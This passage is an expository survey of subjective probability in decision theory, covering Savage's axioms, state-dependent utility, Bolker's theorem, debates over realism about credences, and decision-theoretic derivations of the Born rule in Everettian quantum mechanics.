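| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

For Savage, an act is just a row of this table, a function that assigns an outcome to every state. If the cook is also unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelette, the table needs four states instead of two. If a ruined omelette would lead to a further decision about breakfast, each plan for breakfast becomes part of a separate act. If the table included every later decision, a person would make one decision now, covering the rest of their life. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and recommended applying the theory to small, self-contained problems, but he knew no general rule for choosing them.

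The table contains no probabilities. Savage introduced them through the agent's preferences between bets. Suppose one act yields a prize if E happens and something worse otherwise, and another yields the same prize if F happens and the same worse outcome otherwise. If the agent prefers the bet on E, then by definition the agent considers E more probable than F.

Savage's axioms make this definition work:

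| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| P1, ordering | Preferences between acts are complete and transitive. | Comparisons of probability are complete and transitive too. |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same outcomes as each other in some event, replacing those shared outcomes with different shared outcomes does not change which act the agent prefers. | Adding the same event to both sides of a comparison does not reverse it. |
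| P3, state neutrality | The agent ranks outcomes the same way in every event, except events the agent is certain will not happen. | A bet reveals what the agent believes about an event, without interference from how the event affects the prize. |
| P4 | Which event the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | "More probable" has one answer for each pair of events. |
| P5 | The agent is not indifferent between all acts. | There is a prize worth betting for. |
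| P6 | If the agent prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events so small that changing either act's outcome on any one of them leaves the preference intact. | The comparisons are fine enough to fix numbers. |

P2 is the counterpart for acts of the independence axiom for lotteries, and the common choices in Allais's problem violate both. P2 is also the source of additivity. Suppose rain, snow and fog are mutually exclusive, and an agent would rather bet on rain than on snow. Now suppose both bets also pay out in fog. The two bets had the same result in fog before the change and still do, so by P2 the agent would rather bet on "rain or fog" than on "snow or fog". Someone who accepts P2 as a rule for choosing therefore has a reason, stated without reference to probability, for credences to behave like probabilities in this respect.

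### From comparisons to numbers

The proof first uses P1 to P5 to rank all events from least to most probable. It then uses P6 to turn the ranking into a unique probability function, and finally applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to obtain the utilities.

The second stage is the hardest, because a ranking can look reasonable and still fit no probabilities. De Finetti hoped that conditions like those implied by P1 to P5 would be enough to prevent this. But in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking of events built from five states that satisfies all the conditions and agrees with no probability function. When a ranking over a small set of states does fit a probability function, it usually fits many. The cook's choice may show that the cook thinks the egg is probably good, but not whether the cook's probability is 0.8 or 0.9.

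Savage solved this by dividing the world into many pieces of almost equal probability and counting how many it takes to match a given event. Suppose the walker thinks all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses are equally probable. The walker would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of them, but would rather bet on any 615 than on rain. So the walker's credence in rain lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.5996 and 0.6006. With twenty tosses, the range narrows to about one millionth. P6 guarantees that such fine divisions exist, and as they become finer, only one probability for rain remains consistent with the walker's preferences.

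Once every event has a probability, each act can be treated as a lottery over its outcomes. For example, leaving the umbrella behind is a 60% chance of getting wet and a 40% chance of staying dry with nothing to carry. Savage showed that the agent's preferences between these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a utility function exists and the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. He needed a seventh axiom, P7, only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

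The deduction is sound, but P5 and P6 differ in kind from the other axioms. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, separated rationality axioms, which any reasonable person should satisfy, from structure axioms, which limit the situations the theory covers. An agent with only six states to consider violates P6 if it prefers any act to another, but it isn't irrational to have few things to be uncertain about. Savage defended P6 by arguing that it holds if the agent believes some coin is fair for any number of tosses. Suppes thought it misleading to include coin tosses in the states of the weather when they have nothing to do with it.

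Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, show that much less will do. They replace P6 with two conditions:

- There is no infinite collection of non-overlapping events that are all equally probable and that the agent does not regard as certain not to happen.
- If one act is worse than another, but improving its outcome throughout some event would make it better, then improving its outcome on some part of that event makes the two exactly as good.

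Both conditions follow from Savage's assumptions, but they also hold in cases that those assumptions rule out, such as the roll of a fair die with a single prize at stake. P6 fails there because no possible event is less probable than a single face. But the die meets both conditions only when there are just two grades of outcome. With a third, the second condition can require improving an act on part of a face, and a face cannot be divided.

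Their proof also applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's substitution step directly to acts, without going through lotteries. It replaces each outcome with an equally good bet between a very good outcome and a very bad one.

Gaifman and Liu remove a different assumption from Savage's proof, that there are events combining infinitely many others. Savage admitted that this assumption looked peculiar, since he wanted a probability function that adds up only over finitely many events, but he saw no way to avoid it. Gaifman and Liu derive a unique probability function without such events.

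Savage's axioms apply to preferences over all possible acts, which no finite record of choices contains, so they don't help an observer who has seen only a few choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes ways to check a model's choices for consistency, instead uses a test that the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The test determines exactly whether a finite set of choices between money payoffs fits some probability function and some utility function, provided that every state has a positive probability and that extra money never becomes more valuable as the agent gets richer. Choices that pass the test may fit many such pairs of functions.

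### Roulette wheels and horse races

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a much shorter derivation. They distinguished roulette lotteries, whose chances are known, from horse lotteries, whose chances are unknown. In their theory, an act assigns a roulette lottery to each state instead of a definite outcome. For example, a ticket might give its holder one roulette lottery if Dancer wins the race and a different one if Prancer wins.

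Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, applied to the agent's preferences among bets on the roulette wheel alone, gives the agent's utilities. We can then use the wheel to measure credences directly. If the agent is indifferent between getting $100 if Dancer wins and a 20% chance of $100 on the wheel, the agent's credence in Dancer's winning is 0.2.

To see why these credences add up, suppose that $100 if Prancer wins is as good as a 30% chance of $100. A fair coin will decide whether the agent gets the ticket on Dancer or the one on Prancer. If the toss comes before the race, the agent has half of Dancer's 20% plus half of Prancer's 30%, which is as good as a 25% chance of $100. If the toss comes after the race, the agent has a 50% chance of $100 if either horse wins, and nothing otherwise. This is the same as a 50% chance of getting a ticket that pays $100 if either horse wins. Anscombe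 and Aumann assumed that agents don't care whether the toss comes before or after the race. So a 50% chance of getting that ticket is as good as a 25% chance of $100, and the ticket itself is as good as a 50% chance. The agent's credence that one of the two horses will win is therefore 0.5, the sum of 0.2 and 0.3.

This works whether a race has two horses or two hundred, and it doesn't require events of tiny probability. But it derives unknown probabilities from known ones, so HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* calls it an intermediate theory. It does not explain what the known chances are. JonahS, in *A definition of subjective probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, finds Anscombe and Aumann vague on this point and guesses that they mean probabilities one could estimate from frequencies. The agent must also believe the stated chances, since a bettor who suspects a crooked wheel will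 not treat a stated 20% chance as 0.2. Because the derivation starts from known probabilities, it cannot show that probability has no meaning apart from decisions, as Dai held in 1998.

The concession may matter little in practice. Savage's own defence of P6 relies on a coin that the agent thinks fair through any number of tosses, and Suppes noted that anyone who allows such a coin might as well introduce its probabilities from the start. But Savage infers that the agent thinks the coin fair from its indifference between bets on it, whereas Anscombe and Aumann take the chances of the wheel as given.

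Suppes took a middle course and assumed just one event, independent of the states, that the agent believes to degree 1/2. That allows any number of states but requires infinitely many acts, because for any two acts there must be a third whose outcome in every state lies halfway between theirs. A bread distributor who can order only 700, 800 or 900 loaves doesn't have such acts, and Suppes was reluctant to call the distributor irrational for that.

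### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's agent must have preferences between all acts, meaning all functions from states to outcomes. The omelette problem has two states and six outcomes, so there are 36 acts, but the cook can perform only three of them. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelette whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. An act like this, with the same outcome in every state, is called a constant act, and Savage's proof needs one for every outcome. Suppes could not imagine any behaviour that would show that someone had chosen this one.

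Describing the outcomes in more detail does not solve this problem. Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so treating "I drink lemonade" as an outcome violates P3, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there must be an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Adding more detail to satisfy P3 makes more of the acts contradictory.

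Ramsey's method has the same problem in another form. To find a proposition believed to degree 1/2, he had to offer both "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails". If A describes a whole world, it includes how the coin lands. If the coin lands heads in A, the second gamble gives a heads world when the coin lands tails. Elliott thinks this is why Ramsey, who first described outcomes as whole worlds, left out of some of them whether the proposition is true.

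One could reply that people can have preferences about things that will never happen. The cook, for example, can imagine a miracle that turns a rotten egg into part of a good omelette. Gaifman and Liu accept this but think the cook must also take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside real options. They show that the theory needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, as long as each act has finitely many possible outcomes.

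An outcome can be valued using only the states in which it can occur. Suppose a passenger can arrive by plane only if the flight runs, and thinks it has an 80% probability of running. Give the worse constant act a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1. Now compare two acts. The first gives arrival by plane if the flight runs and the worse outcome if it doesn't. The second gives the better outcome in an event of probability 0.6 and the worse one otherwise. If the passenger finds the two equally good, arriving by plane has a utility of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The passenger doesn't have to imagine arriving on a cancelled flight to make this comparison.

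Gaifman and Liu still include some unavailable acts because, like Savage, they assume that parts of different acts can be combined. For example, a cook who can't see inside an egg cannot carry out the combined act "break the egg into the bowl if it is good, throw it away if it is rotten". But it is much easier to have an opinion about this act than about a constant act, because each of its outcomes can occur in the state to which it belongs. A friend who knew about eggs could also help the cook carry it out. Abdellaoui and Wakker's theorem requires much less of the states, but it still assumes a constant act for every outcome.

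### When acts affect the states

The sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the agent's choice makes no difference to how probable the states are. Suppose a smoker enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to quit:

| Act | Live past 75 | Die by 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 11 | 1 |
| Quit | 10 | 0 |

Smoking is better by 1 in each column, so if both acts use the same probabilities, smoking has the higher expected utility whatever those probabilities are. But suppose the smoker's credence in living past 75 is 0.5 given smoking and 0.7 given quitting. Smoking is then worth (0.5 × 11) + (0.5 × 1) = 6, and quitting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Quitting is sensible, but Savage's axioms, applied to this table, imply that it would be irrational.

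Savage's theory can handle the case if the states describe how smoking would affect the smoker's body instead of how long the smoker lives:

| Act | Long life either way (0.5) | Long life only if the smoker quits (0.2) | Short life either way (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Quit | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The expected utilities are again 6 and 7, but now the same probabilities apply to both acts, and quitting no longer conflicts with the sure-thing principle.

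To draw up the second table, however, one must know that the smoker believes these states are independent of the choice. This is a problem because Savage set out to derive beliefs from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it more serious than the difficulty of finding suitable states, since one may always be able to contrive them.

How much this matters depends on what the derivation is for. The proof is still valid, because a deduction may start from any table. As a way of measuring credences, the method needs only a judgement that certain states don't depend on the choice, and it produces exact numbers that weren't among the inputs. Ramsey also had to assume something about the people whose credences he wanted to measure. The derivation is harder to defend as a definition of credence, because if people's credences are just their preferences between acts, there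 is no earlier belief about independence to draw on when describing the acts.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids both of these problems because it lets the probabilities of outcomes depend on the act and excludes impossible acts. But in general, preferences that satisfy its axioms no longer fix a single probability function.

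## Do preferences settle what an agent believes?

Savage's proof yields one probability function for each agent, but it relies on the assumption that a given outcome is worth the same in every state. Decision theorists call utility that varies with the state state-dependent. If utility can be state-dependent, the same preferences fit many different sets of beliefs.

### A prize that is worth more in the rain

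Ann has a credence of 2/3 in rain, and the weather makes no difference to how much she values anything. Bob has a credence of 1/2 in rain, but everything he might win is worth twice as much to him if it rains. For an act that yields x in rain and y otherwise, their expected utilities are:

- Ann: (2/3)u(x) + (1/3)u(y)
- Bob: (1/2)·2u(x) + (1/2)u(y) = u(x) + (1/2)u(y)

Bob's figure is always one and a half times Ann's, so they rank all acts alike. An observer who assumes constant utility will conclude that both have a credence of 2/3, and will be wrong about Bob.

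Savage's axioms don't expose the mistake. P3 requires Bob to rank outcomes the same way in rain as in dry weather, which he does, but it doesn't require the differences in utility between them to stay the same size. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that the same preferences fit any probabilities, provided that no state has a probability of zero. Suppose Savage's method gives a state the probability p, and we want to give it q instead. Multiplying every utility in that state by p/q leaves all expected utilities unchanged, because q × (p/q) = p. The walker with a credence of 0.6 in rain might really have a credence of 0.1, if outcomes matter six times as much in rain as we supposed and four ninths as much in dry weather.

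Ordinary money can behave like Bob's prizes. Baccelli describes a case with two currencies, following the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. In a version of this case, a trader knows that a euro will buy two dollars if the government falls and one dollar if it survives. The trader is indifferent between $100 if it falls and $100 if it survives, which suggests a credence of 1/2 that it will fall. The trader is also indifferent between €100 if it falls and €200 if it survives, which suggests a credence of 2/3. To choose between these credences, an observer must know whether dollars or euros keep a constant worth for the trader, and the trader's choices between bets don't reveal that.

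Ramsey's coin has the same weakness. If the traveller's credence in heads is 1/3, but every city is worth twice as much after heads, the traveller is still indifferent to swapping the prizes. Ramsey avoided this by assuming that the traveller does not care how the coin lands, which may well be true but can't be tested by offering the swap.

The easiest remedy is to ask people what they believe, though economists who accept only choices as evidence are reluctant to. Another is to study people who can influence the events. Suppose a homeowner's credence in a fire is 1/2 if she leaves dry brush around the house and 1/4 if she clears it. To reinterpret her as we reinterpreted the walker, we must multiply her credence in a fire by one number and her credence in no fire by another, and use the same two numbers whether or not she clears the brush. The resulting credences sum to 1 in both cases only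 if both numbers are 1, so the reinterpretation fails. But Savage's theory excludes acts that influence the states, so this remedy means giving up part of the theory.

Many decision theorists have thought that no other remedy based on choices exists. Baccelli disagrees, and argues that agents who do not maximise expected utility are less exposed to the problem. Buchak's agents, for example, weight an outcome partly by how it ranks among the possible outcomes of the act, so doubling the utilities in rain can change the ranking and therefore the agent's choices. If Baccelli is right, perfect expected utility maximisers, the agents for whom Savage designed the method, are the ones whose beliefs are hardest to infer from their choices.

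### Credences that break the probability laws

If an agent's utilities can depend on the state, its preferences don't settle which probabilities it has. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, asks whether they show that it has probabilities at all. The same preferences fit credences that break Kolmogorov's axioms, if we change the rule for combining credences with utilities.

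Elliott works through Zynda's example in a recent paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Replace each probability p with 9p + 1. The walker's credence in rain becomes 6.4, the credence in no rain becomes 4.6, and certainty becomes 10. Dividing by 10 doesn't turn these numbers into probabilities, because 6.4 and 4.6 add up to 11. The new rule multiplies each utility by the credence and then subtracts the utility once:

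- Take the umbrella: (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45
- Leave the umbrella: (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36

These are nine times the original expected utilities of 5 and 4. The factor is nine for every act, so the two rules always lead to the same choice.

Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them. People have defended probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the probability laws, by arguing that rational preferences satisfy the axioms and that anyone whose preferences do so has probabilistic credences. Given Zynda's distinction, the second step needs support. One could supply it by holding that credences are only a way of describing preferences, or that only comparisons such as "rain is more likely than snow" are real, or by arguing on other grounds, such as simplicity, that the probabilistic description is the true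 one.

The philosopher David Christensen tried to fill the gap with the norm that anyone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, reply that any change to the confidence numbers that keeps their order also satisfies this norm. Their example replaces p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.6 into 0.5 and 0.4 into −1/3.

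### Jeffrey's formula and Bolker's theorem

Zynda's replacement credences rank events in the same order as the originals. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences may not settle even this ranking, although the theory keeps both the probability laws and an expected-value rule.

Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and gives each one a probability and a desirability. If A and B cannot both be true, then

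U(A or B) = (P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

The desirability of a proposition is therefore what the agent would expect on learning that it was true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a swim with friends, which may bring on cramp. Suppose swimming with cramp has a probability of 0.05 and a desirability of −10, and swimming without it has a probability of 0.45 and a desirability of 6. The desirability of the swim is then (−0.5 + 2.7) / 0.5 = 4.4. The swimmer never has to consider a gamble in which a coin decides the weather, because the calculation uses the probability the swimmer actually gives each proposition.

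The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must cover every proposition in a suitable set except the impossible one. It must be possible to divide each proposition in the set into narrower ones, as cramp divides into cramp with drowning and cramp without it, so there are no final outcomes. Two further axioms govern how propositions combine:

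- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If they are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B are incompatible and equally good, and C is incompatible with both and not as good or as bad as they are. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", the same must hold with any other proposition, incompatible with A and B, in place of C.

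Averaging is much weaker than independence because it doesn't require the agent to mix two prospects in arbitrary proportions. Impartiality provides a test for equal probability. If adding C changes the desirability of A and B by the same amount, A and B must be equally probable, and the axiom guarantees that the result is the same for every C. Broome admits that this explanation relies on expected utility theory, which the axioms are supposed to support, but points out that Savage's P4 has the same fault.

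Bolker proved that preferences satisfying these axioms fit some probability function P and some desirability function U that obey Jeffrey's formula. He also proved exactly how far P and U can vary. Set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0. The other functions that represent the same preferences are then

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)),

where a is positive and c is any number that keeps every probability positive. In Savage's theory c is always 0, and only the utilities can change.

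### Good news and bad news

A patient is waiting for a test result. Good news has desirability 1, bad news has desirability −1, and the two are equally probable. With a = 1 and c = 1/2, each probability is multiplied by 1 + U/2. "Half of the good news" in the table means a proposition that covers half the probability of good news and is just as desirable, such as that good news arrives in the morning.

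| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Good news or bad news | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of the good news, or bad news | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| Bad news | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

Both versions give the same ranking and obey Jeffrey's formula. In one, the patient thinks good and bad news are equally likely and cares about them equally. In the other, the patient thinks good news is three times as likely as bad news, but dreads bad news three times as much as they welcome good news. If no proposition is better than the good news or worse than the bad, c can take any value between −1 and 1, and the patient's credence in good news could be anything between 0 and 1.

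A proposition exactly as desirable as a certainty has U = 0, so its probability can't change. For example, if the patient doesn't care how a coin lands, every version gives heads the same probability. The ratio between the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions also stays fixed, because both probabilities get the same multiplier.

Savage's method requires a prior judgement that the states do not depend on the choice. Jeffrey's method does not, but an agent's preferences may then not reveal whether the agent thinks the states depend on the choice. Suppose a hiker must take one of two paths, exactly one of which is open. Taking the open path has a desirability of 1, and taking the closed one has a desirability of −1. The hiker thinks each path has a 1/2 chance of being open, whichever path they take. The same change of numbers as before describes a second hiker with the same preferences,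 who is 3/4 confident that whichever path they take will turn out to be the open one. The second hiker treats their choice as evidence about which path is open, while the first does not, and their preferences cannot tell us which hiker is which.

### Probabilities as arrows

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski have a geometric picture that makes Bolker's result easier to see. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin to a point whose horizontal coordinate is the proposition's probability and whose vertical coordinate is its probability times its desirability. Good news is the arrow to (1/2, 1/2), and bad news is the arrow to (1/2, −1/2).

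Placing the arrows of two incompatible propositions end to end gives the arrow for their disjunction. Here the result is (1, 0), the arrow for a certainty. The desirability of a proposition is the slope of its arrow, so the agent prefers the proposition whose arrow points further anticlockwise. Jeffrey's formula is equivalent to adding the arrows.

We can slide the tip of every arrow sideways by half its height, to the right if it is above the horizontal axis and to the left if it is below. Good news moves to (3/4, 1/2) and bad news to (1/4, −1/2), which are the new numbers in the table. The arrows still add in the same way and keep their anticlockwise order. The same is true if we stretch, slide or rotate the whole picture in any way that does not turn it into its mirror image. The order of the arrows represents the preferences, so calling one direction "probability" is partly a choice of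 axes.

The choice is limited because probabilities must be positive, so every arrow must stay to the right of the vertical axis. If desirabilities are bounded, the arrows leave a gap next to the axis, and one can tilt the axis into that gap. If desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, some arrows point arbitrarily close to straight up and others arbitrarily close to straight down. Any tilt would then leave an arrow on the wrong side of the axis, so only one probability function is possible, and c in Bolker's formula must be 0.

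Requiring preferences to be unbounded in both directions is not an attractive way to restore uniqueness. A desirability scale that is unbounded in only one direction can always be converted into a bounded one, so having no upper limit does not by itself mean that anything is extremely good. Broome says that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explained in intuitive terms what is special about preferences that are unbounded in both directions. Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* instead adds axioms about which propositions the agent finds more probable. These axioms settle the probabilities that preferences leave open, but this approach no longer derives beliefs from preferences alone.

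### Is credence anything more than preference?

Constructivists hold that a probability function only describes an agent's preferences. In this tradition, which includes de Finetti and Savage, the representation theorems are treated as definitions. Realists think that credences are psychological states that help to cause preferences, and that preferences are at best evidence of credences. For a constructivist, Ann and Bob do not differ in belief, which is hard to accept if Ann would say that rain is more likely than not and Bob would say that it isn't.

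Someone can fit the description of an expected utility maximiser without being one. Meacham and Weisberg use this possibility to defend realism about credences and utilities. Suppose Sherlock Holmes acquired all of Moriarty's credences and utilities but kept his own preferences. A representation theorem would still assign Holmes the same credences and utilities as before, although he would no longer be maximising expected utility according to the ones he actually had.

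They then present constructivists with a dilemma. If the theorem is meant to describe people's actual beliefs and desires, it conflicts with the evidence. People drive three miles for slightly cheaper petrol and spend more on the drive than they save, and they leave a room to avoid a cockroach they know is harmless. If "credence" instead means whatever the theorem produces, then most people have no credences, because their preferences violate the axioms. It would also be pointless to tell anyone to maximise expected utility, since everyone with credences in this sense already does.

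The same gap affects attempts to justify expected utility theory. Even if people's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, it follows at most that they ought to be representable as expected utility maximisers. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones wants nothing more than to drink a glass of fine whisky but pours it down the sink. A puritan who maximises expected utility could behave the same way, so if being representable were enough for rationality, Jones would have done nothing irrational.

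Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek also challenge the definition by imagining a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. The monk can still think rain likely, but has no preferences from which to derive a probability. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief should be a primitive notion, one not defined through anything else. *Betting against the Zen Monk* (Elliott 2019) defends accounts that tie credence closely to preference against this example, and against Christensen's objection that beliefs have many other roles, such as causing fear. One possible reply is that the monk's credences are the ones that the monk's preferences would reveal if the monk started to care about something. But then some present fact about the monk has to explain why those preferences would appear and not others, and a realist will say that this fact is the monk's credence.

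### Credences without perfect rationality

Realists still need a way to measure credences, and most people fail the tests that Ramsey and Savage relied on. Some make Allais's choices. Others can't compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star. In a 1998 experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, most people chose the second of these lotteries:

- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
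- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

The first option is at least as likely as the second to reach any given sum, and more likely to reach $14 or $96. It would be odd to conclude that people who choose the second option have no credences.

Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, proves that they can have measurable ones. The theorem concerns only simple bets, which pay a better prize if an event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. It keeps Savage's P4 and P5, applies P6 to simple bets alone, and replaces the ordering axiom and the sure-thing principle with three weaker conditions:

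- Preferences between bets with the same two prizes are complete and transitive.
- A bet is never better than its better prize for certain, or worse than its worse prize for certain.
- Adding the same non-overlapping event to both of two bets does not change which the agent prefers.

Together, these axioms imply that exactly one finitely additive probability function matches the agent's ranking of events. The axioms do not restrict choices between acts with three or more outcomes, so the agent can still make Allais's choices, pick the worse of Birnbaum and Navarrete's lotteries, and leave many options uncompared.

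This also makes decision theory useful for giving advice. Ramsey's and Savage's methods find credences only for people who already maximise expected utility, and so don't need advice to do it. Neth's method can find the credences of someone who doesn't. An adviser who also knows that person's utilities can then tell them which option is best given their own credences and utilities.

Neth acknowledges that the theorem does not cover someone with no opinion on whether life on Mars is more likely than rain tomorrow, or someone who prefers a gamble to the prize because gambling is exciting. Neth also acknowledges that state-dependent utility remains a problem. Bob, for example, meets all the conditions, and the method gives him a credence of 2/3 in rain.

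### When two descriptions say the same thing

Neth suggests that comparisons of probability are psychologically real and that the numbers are only a way of describing them. Zynda considered a similar view, which Meacham and Weisberg think leaves out too much. It lets us say that someone finds one thing more likely than another, but not that they find it much more likely. Yet a person would immediately choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, and would hesitate longer over whether to bet that Bush is an alien or that Dick Cheney is. The size of the difference in credence seems to explain how long they hesitate.

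Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats more than the order of credences as real, but allows different sets of numbers to represent them. Lengths normally add, so rods of 2 and 3 metres make 5 metres when laid end to end. If we instead recorded a length of L metres as 10 to the power L, the rods would measure 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply these to get 100,000. The rods would be the same, and physicists could rewrite their laws to suit the new scale. Elliott likewise regards Zynda's 9p + 1 as just another way to write the same credences.

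Only some of the descriptions that yield the same preferences are harmless in this way. On Elliott's account, two theories share a structure if one fixed rule translates credences, another translates utilities, neither rule depends on the other quantity, and the preferences always stay the same. The 9p + 1 scale passes this test, because its rule works for any credences and leaves the utilities alone. The change from Ann's description to Bob's fails, because the new utilities depend on the state as well as the outcome. Bolker's alternatives also fail. Good and bad news start with equal probabilities and end with 3/4 and 1/4, so no rule based only on the old probability could produce both new ones.

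This answers Zynda's challenge to probabilism, since credences that fit a probability function on one scale may also fit a stranger function on another. It does not help determine whether a particular person is like Ann or like Bob. Elliott, a realist, thinks there is a fact about which one the person is like, even when their choices between acts do not settle it.

### Probability as degree of caring

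If the weights on possible worlds measure how much an agent cares about each world, as Dai was inclined to think, there may be no separate fact about what the agent believes. Ann and Bob both give rainy worlds twice as much weight as dry ones when they choose, and on this reading it makes no difference how one divides that weight between belief and value.

A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why, on this view, people should not care only about the worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people also want to make the other worlds better, and that ceasing to care about them for the sake of comfort would be like changing one's utility function to give everything infinite utility. Dai also asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. Someone who would not do this may already care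 more about simple, orderly worlds.

The commenter thought this was a good point but still wanted to know what they would experience. They remembered wishing for things that had not happened, and took this as evidence about which kind of world they were in. This resembles Finney's objection to Dai in 2001. The caring view explains how someone should choose, but someone who wonders whether it will rain tomorrow seems to be asking about more than what they care about.

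## Can decision theory explain the chances in quantum physics?

Savage's axioms require an agent to have probabilities, but not any particular ones, so they allow a credence of 99/100 that an ordinary-looking coin will land heads. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that quantum mechanics can determine the probabilities if every possible result of a measurement actually happens.

### What 2/3 could mean if everything happens

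A quantum state can combine several possibilities. An electron's spin, for example, can be a combination of "up" and "down". Each possibility has a number called its amplitude. According to the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Physicists usually take this rule as an axiom.

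In 1957 Hugh Everett III proposed that measurement does not collapse a quantum state to a single outcome. Mandolesi (2018) explains the proposal in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*. Quantum states normally change according to Schrödinger's equation, which is deterministic. If the equation also applies to measuring devices and the people reading them, measuring a particle's spin produces a combination of an observer who has seen spin up and an observer who has seen spin down. Each carries on as if the other did not exist. Everett's followers call the two parts branches, or worlds, and call the square of a branch's amplitude its weight.

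Both results are now certain to occur, so it is unclear what a probability of 2/3 could be. The philosopher David Wallace (2002), in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, divides this difficulty into an incoherence problem (how can there be probabilities at all?) and a quantitative problem (why do they follow the Born rule?). *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) still counts the difficulty as the most serious objection specific to Everett's theory.

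Everett's own answer was that, over a long series of measurements, the branches whose statistics depart from the Born rule have a total weight close to zero. But a low weight justifies ignoring them only if weight is already a kind of probability.

### Two equal branches

*Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (Deutsch, 1999) examines how a rational player who knows all of quantum mechanics except the Born rule would bet. The value of a game is the guaranteed payoff that the player finds exactly as good as playing. Deutsch assumes that the utilities of separate payoffs add up, and that taking the banker's side of a game has the negative of the value of playing it.

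Suppose the results up and down have equal amplitudes, and a game pays 10 units of utility for up and nothing for down. Call the game's value V. The banker, who pays out the winnings, has a side worth −V, so the banker's side plus a sure 10 is worth 10 − V. That package pays nothing for up and 10 for down, which is the original game with the results swapped. If swapping results with equal amplitudes doesn't change the game's value, then V = 10 − V, so V is 5. The player values the game as if each result had a probability of 1/2.

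Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, replied that the derivation includes hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace thinks the criticism works only if a single result occurs, but agrees that Deutsch left a premise unstated, namely that nothing matters to the player except the quantum state, the quantity measured and the payoffs. Wallace (2005), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, offers a more direct argument. Compare two games, again with equal amplitudes:

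| Game | Up branch | Down branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prize | no prize |
| 2 | no prize | prize |

The player cares about the prize, not the spin, so they won't mind if someone later erases every record of the spin. Each game then leaves one branch with a prize and one without, both with amplitude √(1/2). The two games produce the same physical state, apart from microscopic details that don't matter to the player, so the player should be indifferent between them. With unequal amplitudes the argument fails, because even after the erasure the prize is in the branch with the larger amplitude in one game and the branch with the smaller amplitude in the other.

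The same reasoning doesn't work for an ordinary coin. Even a perfectly symmetrical coin lands only one way, and anyone who knew which way would bet accordingly. In Everett's theory every possible result occurs, so there is no single result to know in advance. Wallace concludes that no such proof is possible in a theory where only one outcome is real, unless the theory also denies that quantum states describe the world.

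### Two thirds against one third

Now let the amplitudes be √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down, with a prize for up. After the prize has been paid, the player's successor in the up branch makes a second measurement, with two equally weighted results and nothing at stake. This splits the up branch into two, each with amplitude

√(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3).

There are now three branches of equal amplitude, and two of them contain a prize. By the erasure argument, it makes no difference which two, so the player must treat the three branches as equally likely and give the prize a probability of 2/3. The second measurement didn't affect anyone's prize, so the player should value the original game the same way.

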